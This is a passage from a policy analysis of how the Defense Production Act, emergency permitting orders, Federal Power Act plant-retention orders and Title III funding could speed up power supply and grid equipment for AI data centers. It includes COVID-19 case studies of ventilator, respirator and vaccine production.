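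The Justice Department's opinion said section 707 would probably protect Sable from penalties under the decree, but Wilson fined the company, finding that it had broken the decree "without justification". Still, the fine works out at roughly $9,000 for each day Sable ran the pipeline in violation, while August's output would have brought in about $420,000 a day at $70 a barrel. A company could reasonably treat such a fine as a cost of doing business.

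California appealed to the Ninth Circuit the next day. Legal experts told Goldberg they could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the DPA preempts state regulation of energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, said no court had read the act as broadly as Wilson did. He also said the government's reading deserves no deference, since courts now interpret statutes for themselves. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had no expectation either way and was not sure that Gee and Wilson disagreed about the law.

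Other lawsuits continue alongside the appeal. On September 22, environmental groups sued over a later federal permit that waives some safety rules for the pipeline (Pacific Coast Business Times, *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over Sable’s restart of oil production*, 2026). In October, environmental groups filed a brief supporting a state lawsuit over the restart (Orozco, *New legal challenges filed against Sable Offshore Corporation's Santa Barbara County oil*, 2026).

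### From a pipeline to a data center

If the Ninth Circuit upholds Wilson's ruling, the government could try the same approach on a power plant. Alex Hastings, a government contracts lawyer at Morgan Lewis, told Goldberg that orders might follow for stalled projects, including new projects on undeveloped sites. A gas plant beside a data center would suit this approach because it would fall under section 101(c), the DPA's energy provision, while the data center would need a separate national defense finding.

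A conflict with state law would be harder to show for a data center than for Sable. Sable's oil comes ashore at one place and leaves through one pipeline, so a state that blocks the pipeline makes the order impossible to obey. Computing can be done almost anywhere, so if the Pentagon ordered a year's use of 10,000 accelerators and a Virginia county refused a building permit, the cloud company might be able to fill the order from Ohio. To show a conflict, the government would have to order a data center at that site and explain why no other would do.

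Sable's equipment was also already built. The order required Sable to operate it, while an order for a data center would have to cover a year or more of construction, with inspections along the way. Wilson could replace the state fire marshal with PHMSA because PHMSA is the federal pipeline regulator and had already approved the restart, but no federal agency inspects the wiring and fire exits of private buildings. An order that left the county's building code in force and overrode only its refusal to rezone would probably be easier to defend in court.

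Landowners could still block a power line or gas pipeline by refusing to let it cross their land, because nothing left in the DPA gives a developer a right to someone else's property.

Environmental permits under federal law are another obstacle. Coleman told Goldberg that states would keep their permitting authority under federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act. The same reasoning applies to the Clean Air Act, which state and local agencies mostly administer. A large gas plant needs an air permit under that act before it can run, and this is the permit most likely to delay an on-site power plant. A DPA order gives the president no clear power to waive it.

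The DPA can direct energy to a particular customer. In January 2001, the government used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to PG&E, a California utility close to bankruptcy. A similar order might require a utility to serve a military data center first. But if the local substation has no spare capacity, the utility must build another one, and the state commission normally decides how much of the cost other customers pay. A priority rating on the transformers would help the utility get the equipment, but it would not settle how the cost is divided.

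### The other emergency tools

The table compares a DPA order with the four other tools that the Trump administration has used for power and data centers.

| Tool | What it shortens or overrides | Time saved | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA order | State and local rules that make compliance impossible, if higher courts agree | Possibly the whole of a stalled state review | Federal environmental permits, private land rights |
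| Energy emergency, Executive Order 14156 | Federal environmental review of certain energy projects | One year cut to 14 days, or two years to 28 | State permits, zoning, grid connection |
| Section 202(c) order | A power plant's retirement and its environmental limits | None for new construction | Permits for new plants and data centers |
| July 2025 data center order | Federal reviews and permits for large data centers | Varies; up to a year if the project escapes review | Zoning, state air permits, grid connection |
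| Federal land | County zoning, in most cases | Depends on the county | Federal review, air permits, grid connection |

### Fourteen-day reviews

President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 on January 20, 2025. He found that insufficient energy production, transport, refining and generation threatened the economy and national security, and told agencies to use whatever emergency powers they had. The order gives agencies no new powers, so its effect depends on existing exceptions in environmental laws that let them skip or reorder required steps when they cannot wait.

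The Department of the Interior cut review times the most. Federal law normally allows one year for an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of review, and two years for a full environmental impact statement. In April 2025 the department adopted emergency procedures that aim to finish assessments in about 14 days and full statements in about 28. The next month it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in wetlands and rivers, also adopted faster procedures.

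These procedures apply to energy projects, so a data center could benefit only through its power supply, such as a gas pipeline across federal land. The executive order's definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower but omits wind and solar. A developer planning to power a data center with a solar farm would get no help, even though solar farms are often among the quicker power plants to build.

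Critics see that omission as evidence that the emergency is a pretext. Fifteen states sued in May 2025, arguing that the country was producing more oil and gas than ever and that agencies were using emergency procedures for ordinary projects. Dodge and Tucker (2026), in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, make a related complaint about the Sable order but favor using the DPA for all kinds of energy.

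The government's best reply is that demand for electricity is rising quickly, in large part because of AI, and that a grid operator cannot wait for a blackout before acting. Congress also left "emergency" undefined in the National Emergencies Act, and judges rarely second-guess a president who declares one. They are even less likely to do so during a war, according to an expert cited in *Trump’s Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority*. Still, a long-term need for more power plants is an odd fit for a two-week review, since a plant will take years to build.

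### Orders that keep old plants running

In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run or utilities to connect their systems temporarily. Qualifying causes include a "sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" and a shortage of generating plants. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

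Until 2025, the department mostly used this power during storms and heat waves, usually at the request of a utility or grid operator. In May 2025, Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open eight days before its planned retirement, though neither its owner nor the regional grid operator had requested it. He then issued similar orders for an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania and, in December, for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. One of them, Craig Unit 1 in Colorado, had broken down less than two weeks before the order, so its owners would have to repair a unit they had planned to close.

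The department issued more than a dozen section 202(c) orders in 2025, counting renewals and storm orders. Because each lasts no more than 90 days, keeping one plant open for a year takes at least five.

Campbell can generate about 1,400 megawatts, enough for a very large AI campus. Its owner, Consumers Energy, reported that obeying the orders had cost $80 million by the end of September 2025, after subtracting what the plant earned from selling power. That is a rate of about $223 million a year. Federal regulators let the company recover the money from electricity customers across much of the Midwest. The consulting firm Grid Strategies, in a study for environmental groups, estimated that keeping open all the large fossil-fuel plants due to retire by the end of 2028 could cost customers more than $3 billion a year.

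A campus that size would cost an AI company tens of billions of dollars, so $223 million a year for reliable power would be a small part of its budget. Instead, households in Michigan and neighboring states pay the bill, whether or not a data center opens nearby. The complaint about cost is therefore largely about who pays, and regulators could address much of it by charging large new users for the plants that stay open because of them.

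Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in the D.C. Circuit. They argue that an emergency must be sudden and specific, and that the Midwest's grid operator had already secured enough capacity for the summer without Campbell. The department replies that the law covers shortages of plants as well as imminent blackouts. It cites its own July 2025 study, which estimated that the country could face more than 800 hours of outages a year by 2030 if plants keep retiring as planned. That figure depends on pessimistic assumptions, because the study left out many plants that developers have planned but not yet committed to building.

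For AI, these orders mainly help by preserving existing generating capacity. A new data center might use the electricity from a plant that stays open, but it would still need a grid connection and power lines with spare capacity. The same authority can also be used against data centers. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department let grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic call on data centers' backup generators to free up grid power for other customers.

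### The July 2025 order and federal land

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with their power plants, transmission lines and substations. Projects can qualify if, among other things, the developer commits at least $500 million. The order relies on ordinary permitting law, not emergency powers, and tries to save time in several ways:

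- Agencies look for categorical exclusions, which exempt a type of project from detailed environmental review. An exclusion can replace a year-long assessment with a few weeks of paperwork.
- Agencies presume that a project does not need environmental review on account of federal money if that money covers less than half its cost.
- A federal permitting council can put a project on a public timetable and press agencies to keep to it.
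- The Army Corps considers a standard permit for data centers that affect wetlands and streams.

The Corps followed up in its 2026 permits by naming data centers among the commercial developments that can use an existing standard permit. A developer who qualifies can generally go ahead if the Corps does not object within 45 days of receiving a complete application, while an individual permit can take a year or more. But the standard permit covers only projects that destroy no more than half an acre of wetland or stream, so the developer of a large campus would have to build around the wetlands and streams on the site.

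None of this changes a county's zoning or a utility's waiting list. The order may save no time for a privately funded data center on dry private land, because such a project already needed little from the federal government.

Developers can avoid the need for county approval by building on federal land. The day after the order, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It hoped to have data centers operating there by the end of 2027. The Air Force later offered about 3,100 acres at five bases. Several of these sites already have security fences and large power lines from earlier nuclear or military work.

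County zoning generally does not apply to federal land, but state environmental law may. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a mine in a national forest, while assuming that federal law barred the state from planning the land's use. Leasing federal land also triggers a federal environmental review that the same building might avoid on nearby non-federal land. A developer whose county already supports the project could therefore lose time by moving to a federal site.

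### When a faster permit is a riskier one

A court can cancel an approval if the agency's review was inadequate. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Produce Sable Pipeline Correspondence* reports that a federal judge in one of the Sable cases found evidence of bad faith in the environmental reviews, including a compressed timetable and coordination aimed at a restart, and ordered the administration to hand over its correspondence. But the Justice Department announced in May that a court had dismissed a challenge to the government's decision on Sable's offshore production plan. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more leeway in environmental reviews, so an approval based on a short review is now more likely to survive a challenge.

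If a court struck down a DPA order, section 707 would still protect the company from liability for having obeyed it, but would not let the company keep operating. The law firm Bracewell (2026) warned oil refiners that following an order could expose them to legal and commercial risk if someone later challenged it. A data center's lenders would have similar worries, particularly when the DPA was close to expiring.

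Suppose a 14-day review replaces a one-year review and saves 11.5 months, but a court might cancel the approval and stop work for 18 months. By a rough calculation, the shortcut saves time on average if the chance of cancellation is below about 64 percent. This assumes that only the review is delaying the project. If the developer must also wait three years for gas turbines, a one-year review would finish before they arrived, so the shortcut would add legal risk without opening the data center any sooner.

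## Public money for new production capacity

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay for a new production line. A priority order cannot add one, though it can move a buyer to the front of a factory's queue.

### From a shortfall to a contract

Suppose the Energy Department wants to help a company build a transformer factory. Under section 303 of the act, as the U.S. Code sets it out, the process normally runs as follows:

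1. Officials identify a shortfall, meaning something the national defense needs and American industry cannot supply in time.
2. The president determines in writing that the item is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the proposed help is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it.
3. The government notifies the banking committee of the Senate and the financial services committee of the House.
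4. If total aid for that shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government must wait 30 days after giving notice of the proposed action. It also needs an act of Congress authorizing the larger amount.
5. The agency signs a contract and, within 30 days, sends Congress a justification and the financial terms.

President Obama's delegation order, *National Defense Resources Preparedness* (2012), let agency heads make most of these findings. Congress ended that in 2014 by requiring the president to make the determination personally.

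The $50 million limit applies to the whole shortfall, so two companies that make transformers would have to share it. Congress has sometimes raised the limit for a particular product. In 2003 it allowed up to $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics, which can survive in space or near a nuclear explosion.

The president can waive the determination, the notices and the $50 million limit during a national emergency, or after finding that a shortfall would otherwise severely impair national defense. Presidents do this "with some regularity", according to the Congressional Research Service. The national energy emergency is still in force, so the president can waive these requirements now. The waiver does not cover the report to Congress after each contract, which a different section of the act requires. H.R. 7688, the pending renewal bill, would abolish the waiver, but it would also double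 the threshold to $100 million and no longer require an act of Congress to exceed it.

### Ways to pay

| Tool | What the government does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buys goods for its own use or for resale | Paying above the market price normally requires a finding that supply would not grow enough at a lower one |
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy future output | Ten years at most |
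| Grant | Pays part of the cost of a plant or its equipment | The $50 million limit, unless waived |
| Loan | Lends to the company | Private credit must be unavailable on reasonable terms |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a private lender if the company fails to | The company must normally put up security worth 20 percent of the loan |

Section 303 allows spending on "the development of production capabilities", though it does not list grants by name. The law firm Pillsbury includes grants among the tools available to the Energy Department. The government may also install its own machines in a private factory and later sell them to the factory's owner.

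Loans and guarantees need an appropriations act that covers their expected cost in advance and caps the total principal. Section 302 of the Defense Production Act allows a loan only to the extent that private lenders will not provide the money on reasonable terms, a condition Amazon or Nvidia would be unlikely to meet. Guarantees normally have a similar test, but it does not apply during a national emergency. An AI company with weaker credit could therefore ask for a guarantee now, if Congress had set aside money for it.

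In July 2025, the Pentagon used section 303 in a new way, to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The act does not mention stock purchases, and whether it allows them is unsettled. A similar investment in a maker of chips or transformers would raise the same legal question.

### The DPA Fund

The money comes from the Defense Production Act Fund, a Treasury account managed by the Secretary of Defense. At the end of each fiscal year, the fund may carry over no more than $750 million, not counting money that Congress appropriated that year or that agencies have already committed. The rest goes back to the Treasury.

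Suppose the fund holds $1.5 billion on September 30, including $400 million appropriated that year and $200 million committed under contracts. The $750 million cap applies to the other $900 million, so the fund loses $150 million. The cap makes it hard to save for an expensive factory or a sudden shortage, and it gives officials a reason to sign contracts before the year ends.

### The April 2026 determinations

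On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations on energy. Fuel prices were rising because of the war with Iran, and the White House said the determinations would let the Energy Department use money from a July 2025 budget law, according to World Pipelines' *Trump cites Defense Production Act to sign energy-related memorandums*. They cover:

- **Grid equipment:** transformers, power lines, substations, circuit breakers, electrical steel, and the tools for making them.
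- **Large-scale energy infrastructure:** engineering, site preparation, permitting, early-stage financing, manufacturing and "enabling infrastructure".
- **Coal:** mines, railways, barges, terminals, stockpiles, and work to extend the lives of power plants.
- **Natural gas:** pipelines, processing, storage and liquefied gas.
- **Petroleum:** exploration, production, refining, pipelines, storage and marine terminals.

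Of the three determinations that deal most directly with electricity, only the one on coal mentions AI. In that document, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), Trump argued that without enough coal power the country would lack stable electricity for "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The White House determinations on grid equipment and large-scale infrastructure mention neither AI nor data centers.

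The omission matters little in practice to a transformer factory, which can receive money whether it sells to data centers or rural utilities. A data center would have more trouble qualifying because it uses energy instead of producing it, though its developer might argue that an on-site power plant or substation counts as energy infrastructure. None of the five determinations is about chips.

All five determinations invoke the emergency waiver, so the $50 million limit does not apply to them. But a determination provides no money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* questioned whether the government could support so many industries at once and noted that the necessary staff and funding had not yet appeared. Two days after the signing, Hart Energy (2026) reported a consensus in the gas industry that any effect was unlikely to come soon.

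### What the March order changed

The executive order of March 13, 2026 gives the Energy Department only the power in section 101(c), which belongs to Title I. The order's text, published by the White House, does not mention financial incentives, but news accounts sometimes trace the department's spending to it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), for example, describes the order as giving Energy Secretary Chris Wright authority to offer such incentives.

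The Energy Department did not need a new delegation because the 2012 order had already given the Title III powers to every agency "engaged in procurement for the national defense", which it defines to include all the departments that hold Title I powers. Wright needed a presidential determination or a waiver to sign section 303 contracts, and the April documents included both.

The March order may still have sped up grants by no longer requiring a recommendation to the president. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that DPA policy on energy could gradually move from Commerce to the Energy Department, with important consequences for the supply chains that power data centers.

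### Where the $1 billion went

Congress put $1 billion for DPA purchases into the July 2025 budget law and made it available until September 30, 2027. It did not specify what to buy. Roll Call reports that the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind, and most of the money announced by late October 2026 went to such projects.

| Announced in 2026 | Project | Maximum amount |
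|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Work at 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| June 4 | Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| October 16 | Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| October 19 | Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| October 22 | Oil refineries | $150 million |

These add up to $742 million. Two-thirds went to coal and about 7 percent to the power lines. None of the money is for a transformer factory, although the grid determination lists transformers first.

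The figures are upper limits, and some projects are still vague. The Energy Department had not finished choosing recipients when it announced the refinery money, according to its *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The department expects the money to raise output by millions of gallons a day, but experts doubt that it will increase output and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

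At most $258 million of the $1 billion remains. The Federation of American Scientists thought part of the $1 billion might have gone to MP Materials, but it cannot have covered the whole $400 million investment in that company if the Energy Department pays out everything it has announced.

The coal awards could help data centers by keeping old plants running, as the emergency orders under the Federal Power Act do. The export terminal does nothing for its American neighbors, because it is meant to ship coal abroad. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the customers. Cheaper or more reliable fuel might help Taiwan's chip plants slightly, but there are more direct ways to get more chips.

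The power line project has the clearest connection to AI. Its official name refers to "Large Load Growth", and "large load" is the industry's term for very large electricity users, such as data centers. Appalachian Power, a utility in the region, will replace some wires with ones that carry more current and install sensors that measure how much power a line can safely carry in the day's weather. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) estimates that these upgrades will add 290 megawatts of capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would.

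That is about a fifth of what a very large AI campus uses, and the whole project will take 48 months. It also serves a different part of Virginia from most existing data centers, which are in the north of the state and buy their power mainly from other utilities. Some of the money may replace earlier grid funding rather than add to it. According to *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026), the department turned to the DPA as a Biden-era grid program was running out of money.

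### The $30.4 billion request

The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for the DPA for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That is more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion that Congress appropriated for the act from 2020 to August 2026, including pandemic money. The planned uses include $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic minerals and materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the minerals could end up in chips or power equipment, but AI is not one of the listed categories.

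About $30 billion of the request depends on a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The remaining $400 million or so would come through the regular defense appropriation, which Congress postponed in September when it passed a stopgap spending law. In August, the Congressional Research Service's list of DPA appropriations included none of the $30 billion.

Congress gave the Energy Department $375 million in fiscal 2026 for making transformers and other grid equipment, but not under the DPA. The Federation of American Scientists notes that agencies can typically fund DPA projects only with money appropriated for the act. The department could still use the $375 million for related planning and analysis.

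### Compared with private spending

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion on capital projects that year, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. That is nearly $1.8 billion a day. At that rate, their spending would match the July 2025 appropriation in under 14 hours and the $30.4 billion request in 17 days.

Title III money therefore cannot add much to the total spent on AI. It could still matter for suppliers that are small compared with their customers. In September 2025, for example, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million factory in Virginia for large transformers. The $1 billion would have paid the full cost of two such factories. If grants covering 20 percent of the cost were enough to persuade companies to build, the same money would have supported ten.

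### Transformers in 2022 and circuit boards in 2023

President Biden had already issued a determination on transformers in June 2022. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2022) justified aid by citing "the requirements of the clean energy economy". Utility trade groups asked Congress for money to carry it out but did not get it. The Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for the DPA that August, but the Energy Department spent its half on heat pumps, and the Pentagon's half was for minerals. The determination produced no new transformer factory.

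The shortage got worse. By mid-2025, buyers of large power transformers were waiting about two and a half years on average, according to the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, which expected supply to fall 30 percent short of demand that year. Companies, including Hitachi, then announced new factories because prices were high and order books were full.

In March 2023, Biden signed a determination on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. American factories' share of the world's circuit board production had fallen to about 4 percent. The determination produced contracts quickly because the Pentagon already had money for it. By the end of November, the Pentagon had awarded $39.9 million to Calumet Electronics in Michigan and $46.2 million to GreenSource Fabrication in New Hampshire.

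Those awards were large for the companies but small for the industry. Amkor's planned Arizona campus, which is meant to package chips like Nvidia's, will cost about $7 billion, roughly 80 times the two awards combined. Title III can keep a specialized American supplier in business and help it expand, which is useful for military electronics. For leading AI chips, the government has relied mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives.

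### How long a factory takes

Hitachi expects its Virginia factory to open in 2028, more than two years after the announcement. A company that received a grant in December 2026 for a similar plant would probably deliver its first transformers in 2029. Adding a line to an existing factory can be quicker if the company can find skilled workers and electrical steel.

Chip plants take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later. On the same schedule, a plant announced in December 2026 would begin volume production in mid-2031. AI companies would have replaced their accelerators more than once by then, so the plant's owner would have to guess which chips they will want.

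Both kinds of factory would outlast the term of the president who funded them, and possibly the shortage too. Title III is therefore a poor tool for speeding up AI over the next year or two, but it could have more effect on how much equipment the United States can make in the 2030s.

### Political favoritism

The October 2026 awards came shortly before the midterm elections, and Roll Call connects several of them to Republican campaigns. Representative Mike Lawler, who was in a close race in New York, joined Wright to announce the pipeline money. Representative John McGuire of Virginia, whose seat was potentially vulnerable, attended the power line announcement. Vice President JD Vance announced DPA support for a refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton.

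This is good evidence that politicians used the announcements to win votes, but weaker evidence that they chose the projects for that reason. The administration had favored coal, oil and gas since its first day. A Virginia state agency is leading the power line project, and the state's governor, Abigail Spanberger, is a Democrat. To show favoritism, outsiders would need to see which applications the department turned down and how it ranked them.

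The emergency waiver makes the charge harder to dismiss. Under the ordinary procedure, Trump would have needed an act of Congress for the $425 million coal program, and lawmakers could have asked why coal plants deserved more than transformer factories. Congress still receives reports on the individual contracts, but only after the agency signs them.

### Would companies build enough without help?

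The Federation of American Scientists argues that DPA money can correct market failures in grid equipment and reduce the risk of building factories. A transformer manufacturer earns nothing from a production line that sits idle in normal years, even if the country would badly need it after a storm or an attack. The manufacturer also bears the loss if it expands and demand then collapses.

Suppose a new production line costs $100 million. The line would earn the company $150 million if demand stays high, which has a 60 percent chance, and $20 million if demand falls. Average earnings would be $98 million, less than the line costs, so the company does not build it.

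Suppose the government promises that, if demand falls, it will buy enough transformers to raise the company's earnings to $60 million. The company's average earnings rise to $114 million, and it builds the line. If those purchases cost the government $40 million more than the transformers are then worth, a 40 percent chance of falling demand makes its expected loss $16 million. The government loses nothing if demand stays high, whereas it would spend a $16 million grant either way.

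The calculation depends on the government knowing that the company would not have built the line anyway. That is hard to establish in a boom, when manufacturers are already expanding and have an incentive to say they need help. If officials are wrong, the government takes on a risk that the company would have taken without support.

The argument also fits some of the 2026 awards better than others. It fits a coal plant that runs only in emergencies, because electricity markets may not pay enough for that kind of spare capacity. A coal export terminal or pipeline that would be used every day is an ordinary commercial investment, so public money for it needs a different justification.

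AI companies can pay for much of their own spare capacity. Microsoft could reserve several years of a transformer maker's output, as big chip buyers already do with memory. But it would expect to receive those transformers itself, and a small utility could not afford the same deal. A government commitment to buy large transformers for a shared national reserve would more directly help utilities that cannot make such deals. Data centers would benefit too, but only after the new factories opened.

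## What emergency orders achieved during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of these powers, because the government needed huge quantities of a few products within months and used almost every part of the DPA to get them. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counts 73 priority ratings on contracts and orders from March 2020 to September 2021. Twenty-five were for masks, ventilators and similar equipment, 20 for vaccine supplies such as vials, 17 for vaccines and treatments, and 11 for tests.

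GAO also counts 60 federally funded projects to expand American production, worth about $3.1 billion. Only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III of the DPA. The government funded the other 54 under different authority, though people often credit the DPA with those too. In March 2020, Congress gave the Pentagon $1 billion specifically for DPA purchases. That November, GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $687 million of it on defense contractors hurt by the pandemic and $213 million on medical supplies, and to use the rest to support loans.

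### Ventilators from car factories

In March 2020, officials feared hospitals would run out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, began working together voluntarily on March 20, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. They planned to use a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

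On March 27, President Trump told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to use Title I to compel GM to make ventilators. He called the contract talks productive but also said that "GM was wasting time" (White House, 2020). GM and Ventec replied that the order changed nothing because they were already moving as fast as they could (Fortune, 2020). Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, said GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing to the investment. Both sides may have been partly right, since engineers can keep working while executives argue over terms.

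Negotiations continued after the order. On April 8, 12 days after it was issued, HHS announced a $489 million contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators. GM was to deliver about 6,000 by the end of May and the rest by August, well after the projected peak of the pandemic (Michigan Public, 2020).

GM had delivered its first ten ventilators by mid-April, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. By then, New York Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had said in March that his state needed 30,000 more ventilators, was sending spare machines to Michigan and Maryland. GM delivered the last of its 30,000 on August 31. Most ventilator plants made only tens a week. General Motors (2020) says it finished one about every seven minutes and completed the whole job in 154 days.

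Ford and General Electric made another 50,000 ventilators for $336 million, or about $6,700 each, compared with $16,300 for GM's more complex model. In all, HHS placed ratings on nine contracts for 180,906 ventilators at $2.3 billion. It later reduced two of the contracts because demand had fallen. Philips, which had the largest contract, said in August 2020 that HHS was ending the order after 12,300 of 43,000 machines.

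Without the order, GM would probably have made about as many ventilators on about the same dates. The rating on its contract may have helped it get parts, and the government's commitment to buy 30,000 spared GM from guessing how many to make. But most of the machines came too late for the first wave, and the country needed far fewer than officials had feared.

### Masks from China and Minnesota

In March 2020, American factories made about 46 million N95 respirators a month. N95s are close-fitting masks that filter out very small particles. Before the pandemic, most of them went to industries such as construction and mining. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used rated contracts and orders to buy about 889 million respirators from five companies for $623.5 million.

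The best-known dispute was with 3M, a Minnesota company that also makes respirators in Asia. On April 2, Trump told FEMA to use the DPA to get as many respirators from 3M as it thought appropriate. The company said officials had also asked it to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that hospitals there depended on them, and that other countries might retaliate and leave the United States with fewer respirators. Four days later, the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from China, and could continue exporting. A FEMA official told GAO that this number had arrived by September 10.

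A rated order has no legal force abroad, but 3M owned the Chinese plants that made the masks, so Washington could give its order to an American company. 3M also needed China's permission to export them. Micron, an American company with memory plants in Asia, is in the most similar position in the AI supply chain.

On April 10, FEMA restricted exports more generally with an allocation order that barred companies from sending certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. An American manufacturer with long-standing foreign customers could keep supplying them if it had sold at least 80 percent of its domestic output at home over the previous year. The order was a fairly mild way to keep scarce goods in the country, and it did not require officials to decide how to divide them among hospitals.

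By May 2021, American factories could make 281 million N95s a month, six times as many as in March 2020 and more than the country was estimated to need. GAO attributes just over 50 million of the 235 million increase, a little more than a fifth, to four federally funded expansion projects. Manufacturers' own investments probably account for most of the rest.

Still, five of the six funded companies GAO interviewed said federal money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. The companies had a reason to praise the program, but the risk that new machines would sit idle after the pandemic makes their claims plausible.

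New capacity took most of a year, even for a fairly simple product like respirators. 3M received $202 million in April and May 2020 for production lines that would make 468 million respirators a year. In September, FEMA still expected the shortage of medical N95s to last until January 2021, and it had unfilled requests for 2.7 million of them and 149.3 million nitrile gloves.

The ratings could not fix a shortage of meltblown fabric, a fine plastic web that traps particles and is needed for both respirators and ventilators. More than ten companies with ratings were trying to buy it at the same time, so HHS officials had to help them find other suppliers and production methods. The government also gave three makers of filter material $18.2 million to expand, much less than the value of the contracts the shortage was holding back.

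### Vaccines: the money came before the ratings

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department, supported six COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. A drug company normally waits for the results of its largest trial before investing in mass production, because most vaccines fail. Warp Speed promised to buy at least 100 million doses of each vaccine and paid five of the six developers to prepare factories while the trials were running.

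In August 2020 the government agreed to pay Moderna, which had never sold a product, $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses. It would make payments as Moderna reached milestones, even if regulators had not yet authorized the vaccine. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*, Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if it won authorization by January 31, 2021. Regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, 2020, making Moderna eligible for up to $300 million more.

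The advance money and the priority ratings both helped companies get started, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The dates in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) help separate the two effects, because four of the companies had large orders before they had ratings.

| Company | Order for 100 million doses | Priority rating | Weeks without a rating |
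|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | August 11, 2020 | September 8 | 4 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 5, 2020 | September 21 | 7 |
| Novavax | July 6, 2020 | September 10 | 9 |
| Pfizer | July 21, 2020 | December 22 | 22 |

Pfizer is the most useful comparison. It refused a rating in July and agreed to be paid only for doses it delivered after authorization. In the United States, it produced the vaccine at its own plants in Missouri, Massachusetts and Michigan. To make room at these plants and one in Belgium, it spent $150 million and moved other medicines to outside contractors.

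Pfizer won authorization on December 11, a week before Moderna. By the end of February 2021, Pfizer had supplied 48 million doses and Moderna 55 million. A company could therefore develop a vaccine and start mass production without a rating. But Pfizer was much larger and more experienced than Moderna, and had a guaranteed sale of nearly $2 billion.

In December, Pfizer's chief executive asked for DPA help with supplies, and the company's new contract gave it a priority rating for raw materials and repair parts. The Biden administration extended the rating in February to filling pumps and filtration equipment, since a rating on a product does not automatically cover the machines that make it. Bown suggests that Pfizer may have run short because the other vaccine makers' ratings gave them priority for the same inputs.

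Representatives of one vaccine plant told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had typically been available within a week, including chemicals and disposable liners for the tanks where vaccines are made. By December 2020, officials had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Most of the companies said the ratings helped them get a steady flow of materials.

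Nobody knows how many weeks the priority ratings saved. Companies were releasing an average of 24 million vaccine doses a week by March 2021, so if missing inputs had stopped all production for two weeks, 48 million doses would have arrived late. The actual benefit could have been much smaller, since a shortage at one plant would not have stopped the others.

Officials also helped in ways that had little to do with the DPA. They sent military planes to collect equipment from Europe, sped up customs checks and visas for foreign technicians, and lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction. On this evidence, the advance money probably did the most to get factories ready early, while the ratings and practical help mattered more once several companies needed the same scarce supplies.

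Emergency orders could not guarantee that a factory would work properly. Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor in Baltimore, made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at one plant. The plant had to shut for four months in 2021 because of poor manufacturing practices. About 300 million doses reportedly went to waste because they were contaminated or had expired.

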